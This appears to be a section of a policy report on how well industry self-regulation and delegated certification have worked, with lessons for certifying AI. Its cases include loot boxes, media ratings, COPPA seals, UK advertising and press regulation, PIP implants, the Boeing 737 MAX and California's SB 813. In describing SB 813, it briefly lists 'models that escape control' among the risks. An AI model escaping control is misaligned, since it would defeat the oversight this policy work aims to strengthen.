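
Apple's App Store requires games to publish the odds of winning each kind of item. Xiao and colleagues reported in *What are the odds?* that 64% of 75 top-earning British iPhone games with loot boxes did so. In China, where the law requires this, the figure was 95.6%.

That is one of the few direct comparisons between self-regulation and law for the same kind of product, and compliance was much higher under the law. But a legal duty seems to help only where companies expect somebody to enforce it. Belgium began treating paid loot boxes as illegal gambling in 2018, but in mid-2022, 82 of the 100 top-earning iPhone games there still sold them, according to figures cited in *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation* (Xiao and Lund, 2025). Xiao and Lund blame the gambling regulator's lack of money and staff to monitor thousands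 of foreign games companies. The Chinese figure is also less impressive than it looks, because many games there put the odds where few players would find them.

Apple could enforce its own rule by removing games that break it, but it takes a commission of 15% to 30% on every loot box it sells, so it would lose revenue. Stores in the FTC's surveys also earned money from each sale to a teenager, but a chain loses little by refusing one sale, while an app store that removes a top-earning game may lose years of revenue.

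### The British principles

In July 2022 the British government decided to let the games industry try to regulate loot boxes before it considered a law. Ukie, the industry's trade body, published eleven principles a year later and gave companies twelve months to adopt them. In *Loot boxes in video games*, the government's culture department, DCMS, welcomed independent research into how well the principles worked.

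Xiao and Lund took up the invitation by selecting the 100 top-earning iPhone games in Britain in January 2024 and again in July 2024, when the principles came into full effect. A researcher played each game for an hour, gave an age of 17 if asked, and looked for loot boxes. Eighty-one of the July games had them. Three of the principles were specific enough to test.

| Principle | Share of games that complied |
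|---|---|
| Under-18s can buy loot boxes only with a parent's consent | 0% |
| Buyers learn before downloading that the game has loot boxes | 23.5% |
| The game gives the odds for every kind of loot box | 8.6% |

A game failed the odds test if it left out the odds for even one kind of loot box, which may partly explain why the share is so much lower than the 64% in the earlier study. However, the results probably overstate how well games comply in general, because researchers had already publicly named many of these games for breaking similar rules, and some companies had corrected their games as a result. Less popular games may do worse.

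The 0% compliance rate for parental consent depends on how one reads the principle. Xiao and Lund excluded games that refused to let a player who admitted to being 17 play, since there was no purchase to test. The January figure rises to just under 10% if those games count as compliant, even though a child could lie about their age to get in. Xiao and Lund also left out the parental controls on the phone itself. Ukie objected to this before the study began. The objection has some merit, because a parent who has blocked all purchases on a child's phone has also blocked loot boxes. But the games had no parental consent step specifically for loot boxes, and a parent who approves a purchase may not know that its contents are random.

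To prevent an argument over what the numbers meant, Xiao announced before collecting the data that 95% compliance would count as satisfactory and anything below 80% as inadequate. Xiao then asked DCMS and Ukie to name their own pass marks, and both declined. DCMS replied that it was "extremely cognisant of the need for a high rate of compliance" but would say nothing further in public. Without a pass mark, the government kept its freedom to act, but companies had no clear target and nobody could say when the scheme had failed.

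Xiao and Lund sent Apple, Ukie and other bodies their first results in June 2024, including the games that were breaking existing rules on labels and odds. Months after the deadline, all of those games were still breaking them. In 2023 Ukie had warned of "severe fines" and removal from app stores. After the study came out, Ukie said that it was "not a regulator" and had "no formal enforcement powers", according to mobilegamer.biz's *Accusations fly as researcher claims UK loot box regulations are failing*. Ukie also criticized the study's narrow sample, focus on one platform and lack of peer review. The last complaint was wrong, since Peer Community in Registered Reports (2025) had reviewed the study. The narrow sample and single platform limit how far the results apply, but they do not explain why games that broke the rules stayed in the store.

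Compliance with advertising rules was little better, although an established regulator enforced them. The Advertising Standards Authority has expected advertisements to mention loot boxes since 2021, and it upheld Xiao's complaints against companies that didn't. Yet only 7% of the social media advertisements that Xiao checked for games with loot boxes mentioned them, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Study finds most social media ads ignore loot box label requirements*. A few rulings against individual advertisers evidently did not deter the others.

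The government published its own evaluation on December 4, 2026. DCMS's *Government steps up industry pressure on loot box protections* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,300 parents and nearly 2,500 children, which found that 45% of the children had spent money on loot boxes. Parents generally knew about parental controls, but a third lacked a basic understanding of loot boxes. DCMS concluded that the protections had "not been fully effective". A single survey taken after the principles were introduced can't show how many children would have paid without them, but it measures something closer to the government's aim than a count of labels does.

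Ukie agreed to carry out a new four-point plan covering age checks, awareness of the risks, clearer information, and duties to monitor and report. Ukie's chief executive pointed to PEGI's summer 2026 changes to its age ratings for games with paid random items. *UK Loot Box Plan* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the plan is due in late January 2027 and that ministers will consider legislation if progress lags. The government made a similar threat in 2022, when it said it "will not hesitate to consider legislative options". Companies probably fear the threat less now because the government has not acted on it in four years. They may take the European Commission more seriously. In November 2026 it proposed a law that would stop games from selling loot boxes to players under 18, though *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states still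 have to agree on the text.

### When the rating itself is wrong

A store can enforce a rating perfectly even if the rating misdescribes the product. Haninger and Thompson (2004), for *Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games*, played a random sample of 81 games that the ESRB had rated as suitable for teenagers, each for at least an hour. They compared what they saw with the descriptors on the box, such as "blood" or "strong language". In 48% of the games they found content that could have warranted a descriptor missing from the box. In 9% they didn't find content that the box warned about, though they may not have played long enough to see it.

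The ESRB uses descriptors to point out the content that matters most for a rating, not to list everything in a game. The study also mostly left open whether the age ratings should have been higher, so the 48% doesn't mean that the ESRB got half of its ratings wrong. But a parent who wanted to avoid alcohol or sexual themes could not rely on a missing descriptor to mean that a game had none.

The meaning of film ratings has changed over time. *Violence, Sex and Profanity in Films* (Thompson and Yokota, 2004) compared the ratings of films from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from independent review services for parents, and found that films with a given rating had come to contain more of the content that the ratings are supposed to limit. *Gun Violence Trends in Movies* (Bushman and colleagues, 2013) examined popular films from 1950 to 2012. It found that gun violence in PG-13 films, which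 any child can see alone, had more than tripled since 1985 and by 2012 exceeded the level in R-rated films.

This casts some doubt on the improvement at movie theaters. The share of teenagers who could buy a ticket to an R-rated film fell from 46% to 24%, but over the same period many violent films that might once have been rated R were probably getting a PG-13. The film industry could reply that ratings should follow what parents accept, and that parents have become more tolerant. That may be true, but it's hard to verify from the ratings alone, because the same industry makes the films and runs the ratings. The FTC also found that studios advertised PG-13 films to young children, and that one studio had tested such a film on children as young as seven.

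In a survey for the FTC's 2007 report, nearly nine in ten parents of children who played games had heard of the ESRB system, compared with about six in ten in 2000. But many parents thought the system could inform them better about violence, and the FTC urged the games industry to find out why. Walsh and Gentile (2001), in *A Validity Test of Movie, Television, and Video-Game Ratings*, had parents judge products for themselves. The parents agreed when the industry rated a product unsuitable for children, but often disagreed when it rated one suitable, above all for teenagers. These errors favor the seller, as one would expect from capture, though parents who volunteer to judge games and films may also be stricter than most.

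For AI, the accuracy of the certificate will probably be a bigger problem than its enforcement, because a game's scenes stay the same after it is rated, while a model's behavior may change. Graders who compare each new model with the last one may also let their standards drift, as happened slowly with film ratings. If most models become a little more willing to give definite medical advice each year, a grader may come to accept answers that an earlier grader would have failed.

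### Privacy seals and the children's privacy law

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) is the American law most similar to the German schemes. It requires websites and apps for children under 13 to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information. An industry group can ask the FTC to approve its own guidelines, which must protect children at least as well as the FTC's rule. The group must independently review its members, at least once a year under a 2013 version of the rule, and discipline those that break the guidelines. A company that follows approved guidelines counts as complying with the law, which makes this a full safe harbor. The FTC can withdraw its approval of a program and can still sue companies that violate COPPA.

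TRUSTe, a seal company whose children's program the FTC approved in 2001, also sold general privacy seals to thousands of websites. Edelman (2011), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results*, checked sites with the general seal against ratings from a service that tested websites for spam, spyware and scams. By that measure, 5.4% of sites with the seal were untrustworthy, more than twice the 2.5% rate among sites without it.

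Edelman argues that dubious sites have more to gain from a seal than sites that people already trust, so they will buy it in disproportionate numbers if the certifier's requirements are easy to meet. Sites that carried a stricter privacy seal from the Better Business Bureau were somewhat more trustworthy than average. The finding therefore doesn't apply to all seals, and it doesn't show that getting a TRUSTe seal made any site worse. The measure was also a slightly imperfect test of the seal, because TRUSTe certified privacy practices, largely by checking that a site followed its own privacy policy. A site could announce that it would sell its users' addresses to advertisers, do so, and still deserve its seal. Certifying AI models against their developers' own published standards could have the same weakness, since a developer could publish a low standard and meet it.

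In 2014 the FTC charged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 annual reviews of certified sites between 2006 and January 2013, despite promising to review every site each year. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, keep detailed records and report more about its children's program. In 2017 it paid New York another $100,000 after the state's attorney general found that its scans for tracking software left out most or all of the children's pages on some clients' sites. The government had recognized TRUSTe as a certifier, supervised it and eventually punished it. But the supervision was slow, and skipping the reviews probably saved TRUSTe a good part of what it had to pay.

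Reyes and colleagues (2018), in *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"*, ran 5,855 free children's apps from Google's store on modified Android phones that recorded what data each app used and where the data went. Software tapped the screens at random, so no parent could have given consent. More than half of the apps may have broken COPPA, often because of third-party advertising or analytics code that the developers had built in. The researchers also looked at about 240 apps certified by approved safe-harbor programs and found that these did not protect children's data appreciably better than the rest.

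That result is the most damaging of these counts for state-recognized certification, though it has weaknesses. Reyes and colleagues wrote of "potential" violations because the law lets apps collect some identifiers for purposes such as keeping a service running, and a phone's traffic doesn't always reveal the purpose. Certified apps were also a small group, and their developers may have differed from others in ways the study couldn't measure. Still, a certifier could have run a similar test. Outsiders found so many potential violations with automated software, which suggests that the approved programs either weren't testing this way or weren't acting on what they found.

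The FTC has since become somewhat stricter. In 2021 one approved program, run by the company Aristotle, withdrew after FTC staff warned that it might not be monitoring its members properly. It was the first program to lose its place on the FTC's list, about twenty years after the scheme began. In 2025 the FTC amended the rule to require approved programs to publish lists of the services they have certified and to cover complaints and disciplinary measures in more detail in their annual reports to the FTC. Programs must also review how well their members secure children's data and periodically explain the technology they use to check members.

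A public list would have exposed at least one kind of deception, false claims of membership. The games company Miniclip claimed for years to belong to an approved program that had ended its membership in 2015, and the FTC didn't bring a case until 2020. The list also gives researchers a sample to test, which Reyes and colleagues had to assemble for themselves. However, the new rule still lets companies choose and pay their own certifiers. It adds paperwork about the certifiers but doesn't require the FTC to retest any certified apps, so it has no equivalent of the back-checks in the Gujarat trial.

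### What would have happened anyway

The FTC's shoppers, Xiao's label checks and the app tests all measured compliance with existing rules, but could not establish whether those rules were the right ones. A game store that refuses to sell M-rated games to any 16-year-old scores 100%, whether or not the games do any harm. Finding out which of these rules protect anyone would require studying what happens to the children.

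It is also hard to tell how much a scheme has changed conduct. Sales of M-rated games to teenagers might have fallen even without the ESRB, because chains were installing better checkout systems and parents were learning about the ratings. Conversely, some of TRUSTe's clients may have behaved even worse before they had a seal to lose, but Edelman's study couldn't detect that because it compared different sites at one time. The British government commissioned its evaluation of the loot-box principles only in 2024, after the industry had published them, so the best time for a baseline survey had passed.

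AI legislators can still collect a baseline. A year before certification begins, a public authority could test every widely used model on the same few hundred prompts, keep the prompts secret, and repeat the test each year on both certified and uncertified models. If the certified models improved no faster than the others, the certificate would probably be adding little. If they did improve faster, the reason might be that careful developers signed up first, so the authority would also need to compare how quickly each model had been improving before it was certified. If more developers apply in the first year than certifiers can handle, allocating the early places by lottery would make the certificate's effect easier to isolate, at almost no cost.

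## Case histories of schemes that lasted, failed or were taken over by the state

In 2004 Ofcom handed the regulation of British television and radio advertising to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), and it has since renewed the arrangement until 2034. Five other well-documented attempts at delegation were less successful. Ofcom took the regulation of video on demand back from a private body after less than six years. Most large British newspapers never joined a recognized regulator, and India never approved any of the industry bodies provided for in its 2023 online gaming rules. In the cases of PIP breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX, delegated safety checks missed defects that injured or killed people.

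The six cases are useful for comparing why schemes lasted, failed or were taken over, because they differ in what firms gained by joining, who paid, how much the supervising authority knew and whether the state was likely to step in. They can't show how often such schemes fail, because they are a small, selected group. Courts and parliaments also usually investigate certifiers only after a disaster, so failures are better documented than successes.

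### British broadcast advertising

Ofcom's predecessors had regulated broadcast advertising directly. Print and poster advertising had been self-regulated for over forty years, and Ofcom wanted the public to have one place to complain about any advertisement. It contracted most of the work out to three new companies under the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA). One writes the advertising code, another decides complaints, and the third raises the money. Ofcom kept responsibility for political advertising, which the *Contracting Out (Functions relating to Broadcast Advertising)* order (2004) did not allow it to delegate.

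The industry funds the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) through a levy on advertising spending. Because a separate company collects the levy, the ASA doesn't depend on fees from the firms it rules against. The body that decides complaints has an independent chair, and most of its members must come from outside the advertising industry.

Ofcom approves changes to the code, checks the ASA's performance against targets and can write rules itself in exceptional circumstances. If a broadcaster ignores a ruling, the ASA can refer it to Ofcom, which can fine the broadcaster or revoke its license. Broadcasters are responsible for what they air, so they have their own reason to refuse doubtful advertisements.

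After a two-year trial period, the scheme ran until 2014, when Ofcom renewed it for ten years. Ofcom's *Renewal of the co-regulatory arrangements for broadcast advertising* (2014) gives the evidence for that decision. In 2013 the ASA received 15,448 complaints about 5,613 separate issues, up from 9,860 complaints about 2,391 issues in 2004. Yet it upheld complaints in 147 rulings, compared with 175 in 2003, the last full year of direct regulation. Ofcom concluded that the scheme had persuaded broadcasters and advertisers to comply, but a more lenient regulator would have produced the same figures. Surveys found that nearly three-quarters of complainants were satisfied with how the ASA had handled their complaints, including at least 70% of those who lost. That is reassuring about the service but is weak evidence of whether the rulings were strict enough.

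The British Heart Foundation argued that the code failed to protect children from advertisements for unhealthy food. It cited a study which found that children saw as many of these advertisements in the six months after new restrictions as in the six months before. Ofcom answered with its own review, which found that the exposure of children aged 4 to 15 had fallen by 37% since 2005. The two comparisons covered different periods, so both could be right. Ofcom was also judging a scheme it had set up itself, and it would have had to take the work back if it ended the scheme.

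Ofcom's *Renewing the co-regulatory arrangements for broadcast, on demand and video-sharing platform advertising* (2024) extended the scheme to October 2034. *Regulating Advertising*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of the decision, reports overwhelming support among consultation respondents.

The ASA's record outside broadcasting helps explain why the scheme lasted. A campaign group's report, which the British Heart Foundation had used against the ASA, found a "gulf" between reasonable protection for children on television and a lack of it in other media. Most social media advertisements also still breached the ASA's guidance after its rulings on loot boxes. The ASA evidently gets better results where a company has a license to lose. But there are also far fewer broadcasters than online advertisers, and an industry body, Clearcast, screens television commercials before they air.

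### British video on demand

In March 2010 Ofcom designated the Authority for Television On Demand (ATVOD), which had begun as an industry association, to regulate programs on video-on-demand services. ATVOD decided which services the law covered and enforced a short list of statutory rules, such as keeping hardcore pornography away from children. The ASA dealt with advertising on the same services.

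Providers funded ATVOD through annual fees. It first charged a flat £2,900 per service, which angered small companies, and then switched to fees based on revenue. Its board included independent members and people from the industry.

Ofcom had unusually strong powers over ATVOD. It could act alongside ATVOD or in its place, and it heard appeals about which services the law covered. Only Ofcom could impose fines, and it could revoke ATVOD's designation at any time.

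ATVOD's decisions on content caused few disputes. In one case it found that a pornography site, Bootybox.tv, offered free clips to anyone and let any young person with a debit card buy the rest. ATVOD ruled against the site, which then stopped operating in Britain.

Deciding whom to regulate was harder. The law covered "television-like" services, and newspaper and magazine publishers objected when ATVOD applied it to videos on their websites. By August 2012 Ofcom had decided seven appeals, according to its two-year review of the scheme (Ofcom 2012). It overturned ATVOD's decision in two and sent one back because of a newer precedent. ATVOD won the other four, but in three of them Ofcom found flaws in ATVOD's decision and replaced it with its own. In July 2015 Ofcom ruled that the video section of Vice's website fell outside the law, nearly two years after ATVOD had decided the opposite, according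 to a report to clients by Reed Smith (2015).

Ofcom nonetheless kept ATVOD in 2012 and loosened its supervision, for example by no longer approving most of ATVOD's guidance in advance. In 2015 it announced that it would take over on January 1, 2016. Ofcom (2015) praised ATVOD's work and said a single regulator for broadcast and on-demand programs would be more efficient. Johnson (2015), in *Ofcom to take back video-on-demand regulation from ATVOD*, instead wrote that the move followed several successful appeals against ATVOD.

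The efficiency explanation has better support. Most on-demand services belonged to broadcasters that Ofcom already regulated, and one provider had complained in 2012 about paying for regulation twice. Ofcom's *Future regulation of on-demand programme services* (2015) estimated that taking over ATVOD's work would add so little cost that ATVOD's unspent fees would cover most of it, and providers paid nothing in the first full financial year. Ofcom also left the ASA in charge of advertising on the same services, so it had not given up on delegation. The appeals may still have made the decision easier, and Ofcom had reason to be polite about a partner organization it was closing down.

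There is little sign that the industry had captured ATVOD. Companies accused it of claiming authority over too many services, which also brought in more fees, although the law limited its total fees to its costs. Ofcom's takeover ended ATVOD, but it may show that the state backstop worked well. Ofcom moved from announcement to full control in under three months because it already had the legal powers and people who understood the subject.

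### The British press after Leveson

The Leveson Inquiry began in 2011 after revelations that journalists had hacked voicemails, including those of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. It recommended a self-regulator independent of both newspapers and politicians. Under a 2013 royal charter, publishers could set up regulators to write standards, handle complaints and offer cheap arbitration. A new Press Recognition Panel would recognize regulators that met 29 criteria.

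The panel's board is independent of the government and the industry, and changing the charter requires a two-thirds majority in both houses of Parliament and in the Scottish Parliament. The only regulator it has recognized, Impress, got most of its early money from a charity financed by the family of Max Mosley, who had successfully sued the *News of the World* over its coverage of his private life. The charity's money freed Impress from depending on the publishers it regulated but gave other publishers a reason to doubt its neutrality. Most large newspapers joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which publishers fund through a company of their own.

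The state deliberately gave itself little power over content. The panel can withdraw recognition from a regulator, but it has no authority over publishers that don't join one. Section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013 was meant to be the main pressure to join. As Ponsford explains in *Media Bill passed protecting public service broadcasters and repealing Section 40*, publishers outside a recognized regulator would have had to pay both sides' legal costs in libel and privacy cases, even when they won.

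No government brought section 40 into force. IPSO opened in September 2014, two months before the panel existed, and has never sought recognition. The panel recognized Impress in October 2016, and the newspapers' trade body, the News Media Association, challenged the decision in court and lost. Legal Futures' *Press panel pleads with government to introduce legal costs incentive* reported that Impress covered 109 publishers and 193 titles but no major publisher. During debates on the *Media Act 2024*, members of Parliament proposed keeping the protection from legal costs for publishers that joined a recognized regulator while dropping the penalty for the rest. The government defeated the amendment, and the act repealed section 40.

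Impress still met the criteria in 2025, according to the Press Recognition Panel's *Third Cyclical Review Confirms Impress Continues to Meet Charter Criteria* (2025). With few exceptions, the publishers it regulates are small.

The Press Recognition Panel's *PRP publishes updated review of IPSO’s complaints process* (2026) argues that IPSO protects the public poorly. IPSO has never fined a publisher or opened a standards investigation, and it can't order a newspaper to apologize.

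| IPSO complaints | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected or assessed | 7,876 | 6,524 | 6,284 |
| Investigated | 364 | 307 | 364 |
| Upheld at a hearing | 52 | 43 | 53 |

The 2025 figure for investigations leaves out 191 complaints in a category that IPSO had not counted in earlier years. IPSO reported that 68% of its investigations in 2025 ended favorably for the complainant. The panel replied that upheld complaints and settlements together came to less than 4% of all complaints.

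The share of complaints upheld is weak evidence of whether a self-regulator works. The panel treats IPSO's low share as evidence of weakness, while Ofcom treated a low share at the ASA, whose 147 upheld rulings in 2013 amounted to only about 1% of the complaints it received, as evidence of success. Neither percentage is exact, because one ruling can settle many complaints. IPSO's record of more than a decade without a fine or a standards investigation is stronger evidence of weakness, though the panel is not a neutral judge, since it would have little to do if IPSO succeeded.

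There are two main explanations for why the large publishers stayed out. The panel's *Annual report on the recognition system* (2025) blames the lack of an incentive, since ministers never used section 40. Publishers say they object in principle to regulation with state backing, and the News Media Association's *Media Bill* briefing (2024) maintained that ministers had good reason not to use section 40. Publishers didn't join when joining brought them little, but whether section 40 would have changed their minds is unknown because it was never tried. A related incentive did take effect in 2015, when courts gained the power to award extra damages against publishers outside the system, but the panel reports that publishers largely avoided that risk by settling claims.

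Coe (2023), in *Press regulation in the United Kingdom in a changed media ecosystem*, also finds the voluntary system unsatisfactory. Coe thinks compulsory regulation may work for established newspapers but would not suit citizen journalists, and suggests overhauling the voluntary scheme as part of the answer. In June 2026 the Press Recognition Panel asked Parliament to reserve the special legal privileges of news publishers, and any future prominence on online platforms, for those in recognized regulators (*PRP statement on the Government's Media Green Paper*, 2026). Such privileges might attract more publishers than a threat that ministers leave unused for a decade. Similarly, AI developers would have no reason to join a scheme for a safe harbor that a minister might never bring into force.

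### Online gaming in India

In April 2023 India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended its rules for online companies to let private bodies decide which games people could play for money. A body would check that a game did not involve betting on an outcome and that the company had safeguards against addiction, financial loss and use by children. It could clear a game for up to three months based on the company's own information while it investigated further.

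Gaming companies would have been the members of these bodies and their likely source of funds. Each board also had to include people from other fields, such as mental health and children's rights. The ministry could designate a body, object to its decision on a game, and suspend or revoke its designation.

The new duties were to begin three months after the ministry designated at least three bodies. Industry associations applied, but the ministry designated none. Indian press reports in early 2024 attributed this to officials' concern that large gaming companies would have too much influence over the bodies. The ministry does not appear to have published its reasons, so this explanation is plausible but not well documented.

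In August 2025 India's Parliament passed the Promotion and Regulation of Online Gaming Act within two days of its introduction. The Act bans online games played for money, whether they depend on skill or chance, and anyone who offers one risks up to three years in prison. It also provides for a public authority and the promotion of e-sports and games without stakes. The government cited addiction, suicides, fraud and money laundering. Leading companies stopped their money games within days, and the Supreme Court took over the legal challenges.

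The Indian scheme failed at the stage of recognition. The private bodies never operated, so there is no evidence of how well they would have checked games. If the companies that know an industry are the only ones willing to found a certifier, the state may have to choose between a certifier it distrusts and none at all. The Indian rules made this worse because they set no date for the duties to take effect if the ministry approved nobody. In Australia, by contrast, the online safety regulator can write a binding standard when an industry's own code falls short.

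The record is less clear about why the government went from delegation to a ban. Its distrust of the applicants explains why it gave up on the private bodies, but not why it chose a ban over licensing games itself. By 2025 its aim had changed from making money games safer to ending them, which no certifier could have done.

### PIP breast implants

In the European Union, makers of higher-risk medical devices need a certificate from a "notified body", usually a private organization that a member state has designated. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) used TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, for its silicone breast implants. TÜV examined PIP's quality system and the implants' design documents.

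PIP chose and paid its certifier, TÜV. German authorities had designated TÜV and could withdraw the designation, while the French medicines regulator could inspect PIP's factory and ban its products.

In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), a case brought by a German patient, the European Court of Justice described how TÜV had inspected the French breast implant maker PIP. TÜV visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never examined its business records or had the implants tested. In March 2010 French inspectors, acting after reports of ruptures, discovered that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. Staff had hidden the unapproved material before TÜV's visits. Several hundred thousand women had received PIP implants. A British expert review found that they ruptured about twice as often as other brands, but found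 no evidence of long-term toxic effects. A French court sentenced PIP's founder to four years in prison for fraud.

The European Court held that a notified body had to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records only when evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements. TÜV could therefore have done what the rules ordinarily required and still missed a fraud that purchase records might have revealed. Courts disagreed about whether TÜV had been negligent. A Paris appeals court found in 2021 that it had, while Germany's highest civil court had rejected the German patient's claim.

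Fraud was the direct cause, but the record also supports a second explanation, that the inspections could catch only honest mistakes. There is little evidence that TÜV knowingly protected a client. PIP's payments to TÜV may have discouraged awkward questions, but nobody has shown that they did. In 2000 US officials inspected PIP's factory because the company wanted to sell saline implants in America, and sent it a warning letter about serious manufacturing faults. Saline implants were a different product, so the inspection doesn't prove that the officials would have found the industrial silicone.

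In 2013 the European Commission recommended regular unannounced visits and product tests, and a 2017 regulation required unannounced visits at least once every five years. The regulation also required experts from several countries to help assess each notified body. An AI certifier could be deceived in the same way if a developer submitted one version of a model and offered the public another. The certifier could guard against this by testing the public product unannounced, through ordinary accounts.

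### The Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA let employees whom Boeing paid and managed do much of the checking that the 737 MAX met safety rules. It could keep any task for itself, take back a delegated one, refuse to certify the aircraft, or ground it later.

According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 40 staff to supervise roughly 1,500 Boeing employees with delegated authority.

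The Boeing 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically and relied on a single sensor at a time. During development, Boeing more than quadrupled how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated. The FAA group responsible for pilot training did not know this when it agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

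The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found in its final report (2020) that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that some employees with delegated authority knew of problems and failed to report them. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents in this role said they had perceived undue pressure. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard to see the combined effect of the changes.

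The inquiries suggest that the crashes resulted from a combination of conflicts of interest, poor information and too few experts at the FAA. Delegation alone can't explain them, because FAA staff also took part in the certification and approved the manual. But an authority that delegates nearly all the detailed work may lose the ability to notice when information is missing.

The FAA was also slow to act as the backstop. After the first crash, it sent airlines instructions for pilots but let the aircraft keep flying. In December 2018 it estimated that without a fix the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It did not ground the aircraft until March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so.

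In 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over the manufacturers' employees who do certification work on its behalf, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual MAX aircraft, and it restored part of that authority in September 2025. The FAA did not have the staff to end delegation altogether.

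### What separates the cases

| Scheme | Reason for firms to take part | Who paid the private checkers | Supervising authority's expertise | State backstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast advertising | A broadcaster could lose its license | Industry, through a levy | High, from regulating the field before | Fines and license revocation |
| Video on demand | The law required it | Providers, through annual fees | High, from regulating broadcasters | Ofcom could take over, and did |
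| Press | Weak, since section 40 never took effect | A charity (Impress), publishers (IPSO) | Limited to assessing regulators | None over publishers outside |
| Gaming in India | Permission to offer money games | Gaming companies, under the plan | Little experience of checking games | The state could ban the games, and did |
| PIP implants | No sales in Europe without a certificate | The manufacturer | Split between two countries | A product ban, after years of sales |
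| Boeing 737 MAX | No sales without FAA approval | The manufacturer | High, but with too few people | Grounding, after two crashes |

How much of an industry a scheme covered depended largely on the incentives to join. Compulsory schemes covered nearly everyone within their scope, while the voluntary press scheme attracted hardly any large publishers. Full coverage did not improve the checks, however. PIP and Boeing needed certification to sell their products, but this gave them no added reason to be candid.

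The funding patterns in these cases are consistent with the Gujarat trial, in which auditors reported more honestly when the plants they checked neither chose nor paid them. The ASA, the scheme that lasted, is funded by a levy, while in both safety cases the manufacturer paid its own checkers. But six cases are too few to isolate the effect of funding. The ASA also works with licensed broadcasters and checks a less dangerous product. ATVOD's fees did not make it lenient.

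Ofcom's 2012 review offered another explanation, that co-regulation works best when an industry's interests are close to the public's. Advertisers as a group gain if people trust advertisements, whereas a newspaper can profit from an intrusive story. This explanation fits the media cases but not Boeing, which had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes and lost billions of dollars because of them. Boeing's managers faced deadlines and costs every week, while a crash was only a future possibility. AI developers may be in a similar position with rare failures.

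Expertise seems to matter most when an authority can apply it independently of the private bodies it supervises. Ofcom could judge the ASA and ATVOD partly because its own staff regulated broadcasting. The FAA had skilled engineers but relied on Boeing to tell them what had changed in its aircraft. An authority that supervised AI certifiers without testing any models itself would probably be in a weaker position than Ofcom or the FAA.

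A backstop is more credible when using it causes the public little disruption. Viewers lost nothing when Ofcom replaced ATVOD, but grounding the Boeing 737 MAX disrupted airlines around the world, which gave officials a reason to wait for more evidence. Withdrawing a widely used AI model could be just as disruptive. Restricting a single use, such as medical advice, or taking over one part of the testing would be less disruptive.

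A scheme's survival is not a reliable measure of its success. Ofcom may have renewed the ASA's role because the ASA works well, because replacing it would be expensive, or both. Ofcom would learn more about how well the ASA works by rechecking a random sample of the complaints the ASA rejected.

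## Laws and bills that give outside bodies a role in checking AI

Since 2025, American lawmakers have become more supportive of outside checks on AI but less willing to reward companies that submit to them. California now has a law on approving independent verification organizations (IVOs), but it doesn't require companies to use one and gives those that do very little legal protection. Illinois requires audits but doesn't license the auditors. Neither law requires anyone to test how a chatbot answers an ordinary user. Australia's online safety codes cover everyday chatbot behavior, but a public regulator enforces them without private certifiers.

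Bills and statutes are good evidence of what a legislature could agree on, but weaker evidence of its reasons, since legislators can drop a clause because it was a bad idea or to win a vote. They also can't show whether a scheme works, and the audits required by the new American laws have not begun.

### How SB 813 lost its safe harbor

According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), California's SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, and was later rewritten to cover AI. In the first AI version, from 2025, the state's Attorney General would designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant had to submit a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, malign persuasion and models that escape control. A designated organization would certify AI models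 and applications, and withdraw the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

| Version of SB 813 | Who approves the private bodies | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
|---|---|---|
| First AI version, 2025 | Attorney General | A certificate is an affirmative defense |
| Amended version, 2025 | Attorney General, with conflict-of-interest rules | A certificate creates a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care |
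| First commission version | A new state commission | None |
| Committee version, July 2026 | Business and Consumer Services Agency, using the commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Law signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

Suppose a certified chatbot tells a suicidal user where to buy rope, and the family sues the developer. Under the first version, the developer could defeat the claim by showing that the chatbot was certified at the time. Under the second, the court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the family would have to prove otherwise. People who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway, so this presumption may have protected developers less than it seems to.

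Under the law as signed, the developer can cite an audit, and the court can decide how much weight to give it. Most judges would probably have allowed that without a new law. The clause also refers to an audit having taken place, not to whether the chatbot passed. If the auditor had warned about answers like this one, the family could use the audit against the developer.

The bill stalled in 2025. Its sponsor, a nonprofit called Fathom, then told Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that it would bring the bill back with changes, including to the type of legal protection. The protection shrank to almost nothing, and the bill's history doesn't show who insisted on that.

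The chaptered text, the final version filed after signing, expressly says that nobody has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or operate AI in California. By January 1, 2028, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them or ending their designation. Grounds for either include conflicts of interest, misleading audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and funding. An IVO may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

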